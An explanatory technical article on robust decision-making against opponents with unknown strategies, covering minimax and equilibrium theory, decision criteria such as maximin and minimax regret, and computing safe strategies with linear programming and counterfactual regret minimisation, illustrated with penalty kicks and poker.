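# Robust decision-making against opponents whose strategies are unknown

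## The problem and the game theory it needs

Robust decision-making against unknown opponents is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, should act when the result depends partly on opponents whose plans it cannot see. An *opponent* is any other decision-maker whose goals at least partly conflict with the agent's. A driver trying to merge into the same gap in traffic is an opponent, even if not a hostile one. The subject takes its mathematics from game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, and many of its experiments from poker and other small games.

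A penalty kick in football is a conflict small enough to solve by hand. The kicker shoots left or right, and the keeper has to dive before he can see where the ball is going. Karlin and Peres (2016), in *Game Theory, Alive*, assume these chances of a goal for a right-footed kicker:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kick right | 1 | 0.8 |

A penalty kicker who is sure that the keeper will dive right should shoot left, and she will score. If she is wrong, her chance of scoring drops to 0.5. Always shooting right is safer, since it gives her at least a 0.8 chance. She can guarantee a higher chance, without knowing anything about the keeper, by choosing at random, shooting left with probability 2/7 and right with probability 5/7. If he dives left, she scores with probability 2/7 × 0.5 + 5/7 × 1 = 6/7. If he dives right, she scores with probability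 2/7 × 1 + 5/7 × 0.8, which is also 6/7. The keeper cannot lower her chance even if he knows these probabilities.

But she also scores with probability only 6/7 against a keeper who always dives right, when she could have scored for certain. This is a small example of the general problem, which is how to do better than 6/7 against a bad keeper without risking a drop to 1/2.

### Players, payoffs and strategies

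A *player* is anyone whose choice affects the outcome, and a *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. A *strategy* gives the probability of each action in every situation the player can face. A *pure* strategy puts all the probability on a single action in each situation ("always shoot right"), while a *mixed* strategy divides it among several actions, as with the probabilities 2/7 and 5/7.

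When players randomise, the agent's payoff becomes an average. Write $a_{ij}$ for what the agent gets when it takes action $i$ and the opponent takes action $j$, and let $x_i$ and $y_j$ be the probabilities the two of them give to those actions. The agent's expected payoff is

$$u(x,y)=\sum_i\sum_j x_i\,a_{ij}\,y_j .$$

Game theory's guarantees are mostly about this average. A kicker with a guarantee of 6/7 still fails to score one time in seven. The guarantee also assumes that the opponent cannot see the random draw. The keeper may know the probabilities, 2/7 and 5/7, but if the kicker's run-up gives away a particular kick, the guarantee no longer holds.

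In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as with kicker and keeper. In a *general-sum* game, the players' interests may partly overlap. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners separately decide whether to confess. In Karlin and Peres's version, each serves one year if both stay silent and eight years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. Each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual confession. In a zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both sides than another.

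Many games run over several moves, with some facts hidden. A poker player sees her own cards and the betting so far, but must act without seeing her opponent's cards. All the deals that look the same to her form one *information set*, a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart when she has to act. Her strategy must therefore give each action the same probability in every situation in the set. Rock-paper-scissors also fits this description if one player writes down a choice and the other then chooses without looking. The second player faces three possible situations, all in one information set. The number of information sets grows quickly with the size of the game. The test game in *StratFormer* (2026), which is still small enough for exact calculation, has 936.

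Not knowing an opponent's strategy is different from not knowing their cards. In poker, the rules determine the probability of every deal, so a player can average over the hands she might be facing, but they don't determine how likely her opponent is to bluff.

### Best responses, guarantees and the minimax theorem

If the agent knew the opponent's strategy $y$, it would face an ordinary optimisation problem. A *best response* to $y$ is a strategy that earns the most against it. At least one best response is always pure, since an average over several actions cannot beat the best action among them. Best responses are fragile because they tend to rely on a single action.

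A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one such equilibrium, provided the players may randomise.

The *security level* starts from the opposite assumption, that the agent knows nothing about what the others will do. For each of its own strategies the agent finds the worst expected payoff that any opponent could inflict, and it then picks the strategy whose worst case is best:

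$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y).$$

For the inner step, the agent only needs to check the opponent's pure strategies, by the same averaging argument as before. The kicker's worst case is 0.5 for "always left", 0.8 for "always right", and 6/7 for the 2/7 mixture. No other mixture has a better worst case, so her security level is 6/7.

The keeper can run the same calculation and look for the strategy that minimises the kicker's best chance of scoring, $\min_y \max_x u(x,y)$. With pure strategies, the two calculations give different values. The kicker can secure 0.8, but the keeper cannot hold her below 1, because whichever way he commits to diving, one of her kicks is certain to score. The values are equal when both players can randomise. A keeper who dives left with probability 2/7 and right with probability 5/7 holds her to 6/7, which is also what she can secure by randomising.

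That is no accident of the numbers. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), proved that the gap closes in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions:

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;=\; V \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y).$$

This is the *minimax theorem*, and $V$ is the *game value*. Half of it is obvious, since the agent can never guarantee more than the opponent can hold it to. The hard part is the equality, which Karlin and Peres interpret as follows. If the agent has a reply that earns at least $V$ against each strategy the opponent might use, then it also has a single strategy that earns at least $V$ against all of them. Knowing the opponent's strategy in advance therefore doesn't increase what the agent can guarantee, though it may greatly increase what the agent actually earns.

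Why does an equilibrium strategy need no knowledge of the opponent? Take an equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$ of a two-player zero-sum game. By definition $y^*$ is the opponent's best response to $x^*$. In a zero-sum game the opponent's best response is whatever costs the agent most, so $y^*$ is already the worst thing that can happen to $x^*$. Any other opponent strategy leaves the agent at least as well off:

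$$u(x^*,y)\;\ge\;u(x^*,y^*)=V\quad\text{for every } y.$$

The agent doesn't need to estimate the opponent's skill, habits or intentions. It also doesn't need to know which equilibrium the opponent has in mind, because all equilibria of such a game give the players the same expected payoffs, as Nash observed. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) states that equilibrium and minimax play are equivalent in games with and without hidden information. A program can therefore compute its strategy before play starts, without data on any opponent.

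In general-sum games, an equilibrium strategy can differ from a safe one, so an agent that wants a guaranteed expected payoff has to aim for it directly. Suppose that the agent and a friend each decide, without talking, whether to go to the cinema or to a concert. The agent gets 2 if they meet at the cinema, 1 if they meet at the concert and 0 if they miss each other; the friend's preferences are the reverse. In one equilibrium both randomise, and the agent goes to the cinema with probability 2/3 for an expected payoff of 2/3. But if the friend always goes to the concert, this strategy earns the agent only 1/3 on average. The friend may mean no harm and just be playing another equilibrium, in which both go to the concert. To guarantee an expected payoff of 2/3 whatever the friend does, the agent must instead go to the cinema with probability 1/3.

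### A biased opponent at rock-paper-scissors

Now take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The game value is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is uniform: each action with probability 1/3. The opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Against it,

- rock earns 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0;
- paper earns 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 − 0.25 = 0.25;
- scissors earns −0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25.

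Paper is the best response. An agent that always plays it earns 0.25 a round on average, as long as the opponent doesn't change. An opponent that notices can switch to scissors and win every round, leaving the agent with −1 a round. Uniform play earns 0 on average against the biased opponent, and no opponent can push that average below 0.

The *exploitability* of a strategy $x$ is how far below the game value $V$ a best-responding opponent can push its payoff, $V-\min_y u(x,y)$. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) defines it from the opponent's side, as what a best-responding adversary wins beyond its own game value, which is the same number in a zero-sum game. The *exploitation gain* is how much more than the game value the strategy earns against one particular opponent, $u(x,y_{\text{opp}})-V$.

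| Strategy | Against the biased opponent | Worst case | Exploitability | Exploitation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Exploitability belongs to the strategy alone, while the gain depends on who is playing against it. (Published figures need one check before anyone compares them. OpenSpiel, a software library of games for research, reports the sum of both players' exploitabilities, and *StratFormer* halves that sum to get a figure per player.)

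Always playing paper wins 0.25 per round on average against the biased opponent but loses 1 per round to an opponent who always plays scissors. If the agent gives these opponents probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, its expected payoff from paper is $0.25q-(1-q)$, which beats uniform play only if $q$ is above 0.8. That threshold is arguably too high, because an opponent who doesn't favour rock is unlikely to play only scissors. Against an opponent who plays uniformly, paper does no worse than uniform play. How much the agent should favour paper therefore depends on which other opponents are plausible. It can also play paper more often without always playing it, for some of the gain at some of the risk.

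The weakness of uniform play is that it earns 0 against every opponent, even one who always throws rock. Equilibrium strategies in other games do a little better. In general, an equilibrium strategy earns exactly $V$ against every action that the opponent would sometimes use at equilibrium, and at least $V$ against every other action. It can therefore profit when the opponent takes actions that equilibrium play never uses, but it gains nothing extra when the opponent only uses equilibrium actions in the wrong proportions.

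The game Plus One, described by Karlin and Peres, illustrates both cases. Two players each write a whole number from 1 up to some limit. If the numbers differ by one, the higher number wins $1; if they differ by more, the higher number pays $2. At equilibrium both players use only 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the game value is 0. Against someone who always writes 4, this strategy makes $1.25 a round on average, without any model of the opponent. Against someone who always writes 1, it makes nothing on average, though a player who always wrote 2 would make $1 a round.

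### What the agent may not know

The security level depends only on the agent's own payoffs. An agent satisfied with it can ignore what the opponent wants, how clever it is and whether it is learning. Not knowing these things matters when the agent wants or needs more than the security level guarantees. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys methods for predicting other agents' actions, goals and beliefs, and sorts them partly by their assumptions, such as whether the other agent randomises or whether its behaviour stays fixed. "Unknown opponent" can mean at least four things.

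The agent may not know the opponent's current strategy. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes an opponent that plays rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. The natural estimate is that it plays them with probabilities 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15, and the best response to that estimate is scissors. But a short record gives a poor estimate, and a best response to a poor estimate can do worse than a strategy chosen without any estimate.

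The opponent may be changing its strategy, and may be doing so in response to the agent. The natural estimate in that example assumes fixed probabilities. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* gives the counterexample of an opponent that plays rock, then paper, then scissors, in a fixed order. If the cycle repeats, each move is played a third of the time, so an agent that only counts moves would mistake this opponent for a perfect equilibrium player, even though the agent could win every round by watching the order. The cycling opponent ignores the agent, but an adapting opponent can learn from the agent's success. The more steadily the agent plays paper, the more reason the opponent has to try scissors. The record may therefore describe a strategy that the opponent has already dropped, perhaps because of what the agent did.

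In a zero-sum game, the opponent's goals are by definition the opposite of the agent's. In other games, the agent may not know the opponent's goals. It then cannot tell which outcomes both would accept, and has little basis for predicting the opponent's behaviour in situations it hasn't yet seen.

Last, the agent may not know how rational the opponent is. Albrecht and Stone recall that early chess programs planned against a "worst-case, foolproof opponent", and that researchers then saw how much they could gain by exploiting real players' biases and limited calculation. Such players are commonly modelled as *quantal* opponents, which pick better actions more often than worse ones but don't always pick the best. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) compares several ways of playing against them. In randomly generated zero-sum games, the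 equilibrium computed for a quantal opponent was highly exploitable by a fully rational one. An agent that assumes perfect play misses gains against weaker players, but relying on a particular kind of mistake leaves it exposed to any opponent that doesn't make it.

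## Choosing what the guarantee must cover

The kicker's guarantee of 6/7 covers every possible keeper. That is reasonable in a penalty shoot-out, where the keeper is trying to minimize her payoff. In a business deal or a motorway merge, most counterparts have little to gain from harming the agent, and a strategy that protects against all of them equally can sacrifice a lot of payoff. So before computing a strategy, the agent's designer has to choose a *criterion* that specifies which opponents count and what counts as doing badly against them.

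Suppose that a firm can share a design with a new partner (action A) or keep it in-house (action B). Its payoffs are:

| | Cooperative counterpart | Hostile counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 |

If the firm plays A with probability $p$, it expects $2+8p$ from a cooperative counterpart and $1-p$ from a hostile one.

### Four criteria

*Maximin* chooses a strategy that achieves the security level, $\max_x\min_y u(x,y)$, where $y$ ranges over everything the opponent could do. Here the worst case is always the hostile counterpart, so the firm maximises $1-p$ by setting $p=0$. It plays B and is guaranteed at least 1. The calculation doesn't use the probability of meeting a hostile counterpart, so the answer would be the same if only one partner in a million were hostile.

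The statistician Abraham Wald applied this rule to decisions in general. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces it from a 1939 paper to a 1950 book, by which time Wald was treating a statistical problem as a game against Nature. He thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature wished people harm, though he didn't believe that it did.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published 1954), Savage thought maximin untenable and gave the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under maximin, the owner should replace it, which may be reasonable. But suppose the owner can first run a free test that is right 99% of the time. If the ladder is defective, an owner who trusts the test expects to lose 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09. This is worse than the certain loss of 1, so maximin still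 requires replacing the ladder, whatever the test shows. Only a perfect test could make keeping it acceptable. An agent that follows maximin can therefore ignore nearly conclusive evidence.

Savage's alternative was to judge a strategy by how far it falls short of the best reply to the opponent actually met. This shortfall is the *regret*, although Savage preferred "loss" because "regret" sounded too emotional. *Minimax regret* makes the largest regret as small as possible:

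$$\min_x\max_y\Big[\max_{x'}u(x',y)-u(x,y)\Big].$$

The owner who trusts the ladder test has an expected regret of at most 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, against 2 for one who throws away a sound ladder, so this rule favors trusting the test. In the firm's problem, the best reply earns 10 against a cooperative counterpart and 1 against a hostile one. If the firm shares the design with probability $p$, its expected regrets are $10-(2+8p)=8(1-p)$ and $1-(1-p)=p$, respectively. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $p=8/9$, where the firm's expected regret is 8/9 against either counterpart.

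Minimax regret also does not depend on how likely each case is. Savage's example is an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. A bettor following the rule would toss a coin to choose a side, though almost anyone would have bet against obsolescence.

A stranger defect, which Savage credits to Chernoff, is that adding an option can change the choice among the old ones. Suppose the firm must pick one action outright. The largest regret is 1 for A and 8 for B, so it picks A. Now add an action C that pays −1 against a cooperative counterpart and 10 against a hostile one. The largest regrets become 10 for A, 9 for B and 11 for C, so the firm switches to B. Savage replied that nobody claims the rule finds the best act. It is a rule of thumb, most persuasive when the largest regret is small compared with what is at stake.

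The third criterion uses probabilities. Let $\theta$ stand for a type of opponent, $y_\theta$ for how that type plays, and $\pi(\theta)$ for the agent's *prior*, the probability it gives to each type before play. The agent then maximises its expected payoff:

$$\max_x\sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\,u(x,y_\theta).$$

Savage worked out the theory for a single decision-maker, and Giocoli recounts how John Harsanyi and others made it the basis of games in which players are unsure about each other. If the counterpart is hostile with probability $h$, A earns $10(1-h)$ on average and B earns $2-h$, so A is better whenever $h$ is below 8/9. As with any best response, the decision-maker does not need to randomise.

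The prior may be wrong. A firm that puts $h$ at 50% plays A every time and earns nothing if every partner is hostile. Savage, who believed in personal probabilities, admitted that many of them are too vague to act on with confidence. Nehama considers games in which a player knows too little about the others' preferences to form a prior. Wald's rule still applies there, but Nehama finds it too coarse and proposes a refinement.

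Between one prior and no prior lies *maximin over a restricted set*. The designer names a set $Y$ of opponents that seem possible and asks for the best worst case within it:

$$\max_x\min_{y\in Y}u(x,y).$$

In statistics, Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good proposed a version for people who have some prior information but not a full prior. If the firm is confident partners are hostile at most half the time, A guarantees an expected 5 and B only 1.5. If they could be hostile up to 90% of the time, A guarantees 1 and B 1.1, so the firm plays B. However, the guarantee does not cover opponents outside $Y$ unless the designer also caps the loss against every opponent, as ε-safe responses do.

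| Criterion | Choice | Against cooperative | Against hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | B | 2 | 1 |
| Minimax regret | A with probability 8/9 | 9.11 | 0.11 |
| Prior, hostility 50% | A | 10 | 0 |
| Maximin, hostility 10% to 90% | B | 2 | 1 |

The last two rows could describe the same evidence. A designer who knows only that hostility lies between 10% and 90% might take the midpoint as a prior and play A, or guard against the whole range and play B.

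The criteria are closer to each other than they look. Wald proved that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax strategy is also the best choice for some prior. In the firm's problem, B is the best choice if $h$ is at least 8/9, so a firm that follows maximin behaves as if it believed at least 8/9 of its partners were hostile. This is useful to know even for a designer who dislikes priors, because it may be a belief that nobody in the firm holds. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares such criteria by the axioms they satisfy, but a designer usually learns more by working out what each one would do in the case at hand.

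### When the opponent has interests of its own

Unlike nature, an opponent has payoffs of its own. Suppose the firm's counterpart earns 5 by cooperating and loses 5 by being hostile, whatever the firm does. Maximin still leads to B. The firm gives up 8 to protect itself from a counterpart that would have to give up 10 to harm it. If the counterpart cares at all about its own payoff, the firm should play A and collect 10.

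This is why maximin is often too cautious in general-sum games. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern, who defined the security level as what a player can get even from an opponent "guided by the desire to inflict a loss". Assuming that desire adds nothing in a zero-sum game, where the player's loss is the opponent's gain, but in other games it is an extra assumption that is often false.

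Ignoring the opponent's payoffs also has advantages. The agent can't be wrong about payoffs it never uses, and the rule doesn't always reduce what it earns. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, show that in some general-sum games two maximin players each earn more than they would at any equilibrium. Such games exist whenever both players have at least two actions and one of them has at least three, and they keep this property when payoffs change slightly. A maximin player may therefore earn well above the guaranteed amount.

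### Why an equilibrium strategy is not a safe substitute

If the agent uses an equilibrium strategy instead, the guarantee can fail in a general-sum game, as it did with the cinema and the concert. An equilibrium strategy takes the opponent's interests into account, but the action that is best for the opponent can differ from the one that is worst for the agent. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy would be just as safe.

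A game from Ismail shows how little it takes. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Bottom | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the agent plays top with probability 3/4 and the opponent plays left with probability 1/2. The agent's expected payoff is then 3. The opponent expects 4 from either action, so it has no incentive to keep to the equilibrium mixture. If it always plays right, it still expects 4, but the agent's expected payoff drops to 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 5 = 2. The agent can guarantee an expected payoff of 3 by playing top and bottom equally often, which is its maximin strategy. The equilibrium strategy is therefore riskier than the maximin strategy, with no higher expected payoff at equilibrium. Harsanyi argued that players should use maximin in games like this, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven report that Robert Aumann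 found it hard to see why anyone would do otherwise.

Yet a small change to the game makes maximin look unreasonable. Suppose each player can also stay at home for a payoff of 0, and anyone who turns up alone loses 0.01. The agent can no longer guarantee 3, because the opponent might stay at home. Under maximin, the agent therefore stays at home too, giving up an expected payoff of 3 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01. But the opponent would give up at least 3 by staying at home, since it earns 7 from left and 3 from right against an agent who plays top and bottom equally often.

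*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) gives an example with higher stakes, in which a defender guards one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. Under the example's payoffs, the defender's equilibrium and maximin strategies both have an expected payoff of about −0.96 if the attacker plays the equilibrium strategy. An attacker who always chooses the first target loses nothing by doing so, but lowers the expected payoff of the defender's equilibrium strategy to about −3.06, while that of the maximin strategy stays at about −0.96.

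The problem is worse when a game has several equilibria. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for a single-lane bridge. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both go straight, each loses 10, and if both swerve, each gets 0. In one equilibrium the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, and in another they do the reverse. If each goes straight, expecting the other to swerve, both are following equilibrium strategies and they crash. Either could have limited their own loss to 1 by swerving. Going straight would still be an equilibrium strategy if each driver lost 10,000 in a crash, so playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't limit how much a player can lose. Ganzfried concludes that neither maximin nor equilibrium is compelling by itself, and proposes *safe equilibrium*, which assumes that opponents are rational with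 some stated probability.

### Three or more players

With more than two players, the guarantee can fail even when the payoffs add up to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. If all three match, nobody pays. Everyone tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium. The agent then loses 2 a quarter of the time, when it is the odd one out, and gains 1 half the time, when another player is, so it gets 0 on average.

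If one of the others stops tossing and always shows heads, the agent still averages 0. If both do, it matches them half the time and loses 2 the other half, for an average of −1. They may both do this without conspiring, simply because they like heads. An equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone, so it doesn't cover what happens when two change at once.

What remains is the security level against a coalition of all the others. For player $i$, with $a_{-i}$ standing for any combination of the others' actions, it is

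$$\max_{x_i}\min_{a_{-i}}u_i(x_i,a_{-i}).$$

This treats the other players as a single opponent, so the minimax theorem applies again. In the coin game, the most the agent can guarantee is −1, which it does by tossing a fair coin. A coalition can hold it to exactly that by secretly agreeing to show two heads or two tails with equal probability. If the two players randomise separately, an agent that knows their probabilities can get at least 0, but an agent that doesn't know them has to plan for −1.

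This guarantee tends to become useless as the number of players grows. No driver can guarantee a safe journey if all the other drivers are plotting against them. The designer usually has to say which players could plausibly act together, which brings back the restricted set.

### Questions to answer before choosing

The choice depends partly on whether the agent can absorb a single bad outcome. Expected payoff is an average, and a firm that goes bankrupt in its first deal has no later deals to offset the loss. Often the designer can account for this by including the full loss in the payoffs. If sharing the design with a hostile partner loses the firm 1,000, A is the better choice only when the chance of hostility is below about 0.8%, instead of 8/9. Maximin is easier to defend if the designer cannot put a number on the loss or does not trust such a small probability.

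Repeated play strengthens the case for trying A. A firm that will meet the same partner a hundred times can try A once. It loses 1 compared with playing B if the partner is hostile, but gains 8 in every round if the partner is cooperative. This argument is weaker when later rounds have higher stakes, because a partner may behave well until there is something worth stealing.

The designer should then ask whether the opponent gains by harming the agent. If it does, the worst case is a reasonable prediction and maximin gives up little payoff. If harming the agent lowers the opponent's own payoff, the designer can reasonably leave some of the worst cases out of $Y$. But the designer may be wrong about the opponent's payoffs. As Ganzfried points out, an opponent that looks irrational may just have a different model of the game.

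The last question is whether the data are good enough for the decision. Suppose that five of the firm's last ten partners were hostile. Ten partners are too few for a precise estimate, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the hostile share runs from about 19% to 81%. But the whole interval is below 8/9, so the firm can play A without a better estimate, provided that the next partner comes from the same population as the last ten. That may not be true if partners know how the firm chooses, because a firm known to share its designs will attract people who want to steal them.

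## Computing a strategy with a worst-case guarantee

A designer who chooses maximin still has to compute the strategy. This took a line of algebra for the penalty kick, but it can take months of computer time for a real card game. The methods below are for two-player zero-sum games, except where noted.

### Small games: the linear programme

Suppose these are the agent's payoffs:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
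|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −2 | 1 |

Always playing row 1 guarantees the agent only −1, and always playing row 2 guarantees only −2. If the agent plays row 1 with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $3p-2(1-p)=5p-2$ against column 1 and $-p+(1-p)=1-2p$ against column 2. The first payoff rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $p=3/7$. The agent then gets 1/7 on average, whatever the opponent does.

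With dozens of actions on each side, the agent needs a *linear programme*, a problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear. Standard software solves these quickly. The trick is to treat the guarantee itself as an unknown, $v$, and push it as high as possible:

$$\max_{x,v}\; v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i a_{ij}\ge v\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \sum_i x_i=1,\qquad x_i\ge 0.$$

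Each opponent action $j$ adds one constraint. As before, the agent doesn't need to check the opponent's mixed strategies. In the example, the constraints are $3x_1-2x_2\ge v$ and $-x_1+x_2\ge v$.

The opponent can also look for the strategy that puts the lowest upper limit on the agent's expected payoff. Here it plays column 1 with probability 2/7, which limits the agent to 1/7. The agent's and opponent's problems are *duals*, and by a general theorem their solutions have equal value, which gives another proof of the minimax theorem. This also makes the answer easy to check, because if one strategy guarantees the agent at least 1/7 and the other limits it to at most 1/7, neither side can improve its guarantee.

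The programme uses only the agent's own payoffs, so it also finds the security level in a general-sum game. A designer who has restricted the opponent to a short list of strategies can instead write one constraint for each strategy.

### Games with several moves

Kuhn poker is about the smallest game with real bluffing. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player can bet another chip or pass. If the first player bets, the second either calls with another chip or folds and loses the chip already put in. If the first player passes, the second may bet, and the first must then call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

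Each player has six information sets (three cards times two betting situations) with two actions in each, and therefore $2^6=64$ pure strategies. A linear programme handles a 64-by-64 table easily, but each additional information set with two actions doubles the player's number of strategies. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Leduc hold'em, which has six cards, 288 information sets and more than $10^{86}$ pure strategies.

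Romanovskii found a change of variables in 1962 that avoids this problem, and Koller and others later developed it. If a player bets with probability $r$ and later calls with probability $s$, the payoff contains the product $rs$, so the problem is no longer linear. The *sequence form* instead uses the probability of the whole sequence "bet, then call" as the variable. Linear equations keep these probabilities consistent. For example, the probabilities of "bet, then call" and "bet, then fold" must add up to the probability of "bet". This makes the problem linear again, and its size grows in proportion to the game tree instead of exponentially.

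Even so, this approach can only handle game trees with up to about $10^8$ positions, according to Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (2015). The simplest form of poker that people play competitively has about $10^{17}$ positions.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which could solve larger games than earlier methods. Two copies of a program play each other many times, and each shifts towards the actions that would have earned it more than the ones it took.

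The rule for shifting between actions is *regret matching*, which picks each action with probability proportional to its total regret so far. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors. A player who throws rock and loses to paper would have earned 1 more with paper and 2 more with scissors, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. The player's next probabilities are therefore 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If the player then throws scissors and loses to rock, the new regrets are 1, 2 and 0. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Negative totals count as zero, and if no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random.

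An opponent who knew the rule could predict the player's bias and exploit it every round. This doesn't matter in self-play, because the rounds are only a calculation. Against a real opponent, the agent will use the average of the strategies from all the rounds, not the strategy from any single round.

The average is safe for the following reason. Suppose that after many rounds each side's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $g$ be the agent's average payoff. Since the opponent has little regret, no fixed strategy would have held the agent below $g-\varepsilon$. The agent's average strategy $\bar x$ therefore earns at least $g-\varepsilon$ against everything. The agent has little regret either, so no fixed strategy would have earned it more than $g+\varepsilon$. But its equilibrium strategy would have earned at least the game value $V$, so $g\ge V-\varepsilon$. Together these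 give

$$u(\bar x,y)\ \ge\ V-2\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } y.$$

The exploitability of the average strategy is at most $2\varepsilon$, and it goes to zero as the regrets do. The last round's strategy has no similar guarantee and may still be swinging back and forth.

To apply this to a game with several moves, CFR keeps a separate set of regrets at every information set:

1. Start with uniform probabilities everywhere.
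2. At each information set, work out what each action would earn if both players then followed their current strategies.
3. Subtract what the player's current mixture earns there. Multiply the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to this point if the player were trying to get there.
4. Add the result to that action's running total, and use regret matching on the totals to get the next strategy.
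5. Repeat, and output the average strategy. The average at each information set gives more weight to rounds in which the player's own strategy was more likely to lead there.

For player $i$, the total for action $a$ at information set $I$ after $T$ rounds is

$$R^T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi^t_{-i}(I)\,\big[u_i(\sigma^t_{I\to a},I)-u_i(\sigma^t,I)\big].$$

Here $\sigma^t$ is both players' strategies in round $t$, $\sigma^t_{I\to a}$ is the same strategies with $a$ always chosen at $I$, and $\pi^t_{-i}(I)$ is the weight in step 3. The weight is called "counterfactual" because it excludes the probability that the player's own strategy leads to $I$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if the weight included this probability, a player could stop learning about situations it rarely enters.

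For example, the second player in Kuhn poker may hold a queen and face a bet. In the first round all choices are uniform, so the bettor is equally likely to have the jack or the king. Folding loses 1. Calling wins 2 or loses 2, for an average of 0. The current half-and-half mixture loses 0.5 on average, so calling is better than the mixture by 0.5 and folding is worse by 0.5. Each difference is multiplied by 1/6, which is the 1/3 chance of getting the queen times the 1/2 chance that the first player bets. The totals are then 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so in round two this player always calls.

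The first player's regrets favour betting with a jack over passing, so in round two it bluffs with every jack. It loses 2 chips each time, and in round three it bluffs with only 3/8 of its jacks. At equilibrium the second player calls with a third of its queens, and the first player bluffs with at most a third of its jacks. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2014) gives the first player's security level as −1/18 of a chip per hand, which means the first player can do no better than limit its expected loss to that amount against a worst-case opponent.

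Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of its positive regrets at the separate information sets. An algorithm can therefore reduce the total by working on each information set separately. Their bound on the average regret after $T$ rounds is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. A later version, CFR+, resets negative cumulative regrets to zero after every round, so an action that did badly in the past is played again as soon as it proves useful. In practice its error falls roughly as $1/T$.

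CFR also needs much less memory than linear programming. According to Bowling and colleagues, CFR's memory use grows in proportion to the number of information sets, while that of efficient linear programming methods grows with the square of that number.

### Solving a smaller game instead

When a game is still too big, the designer can solve a simplified version, called an *abstraction*, and use the resulting strategy, called the *blueprint*, in the real game. An abstraction of poker can merge similar hands, so that the program plays them identically, or leave out most bet sizes. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten groups in each betting round of limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. This cut the number of information sets from $3.19\times10^{14}$ to $5.73\times10^7$.

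CFR solved that smaller game in under 14 days on four processors. Exploitability in poker is usually measured in thousandths of a big blind (the basic stake) per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 of these units. The strategy's exploitability was about 2.2 within the abstract game. It can be far higher in the full game, because real opponents aren't bound by the groups. A program that the University of Alberta built with a form of CFR and entered in the 2007 computer poker competition had a full-game exploitability of 298.

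In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) measured how merging information sets affects exploitability in a shortened poker game. The game has nearly 1.3 million information sets for each sequence of bets after the first shared cards. Merging them into 200 groups gave a blueprint strategy with an exploitability of 284, compared with 165 for 2,000 groups and 41 for 30,000.

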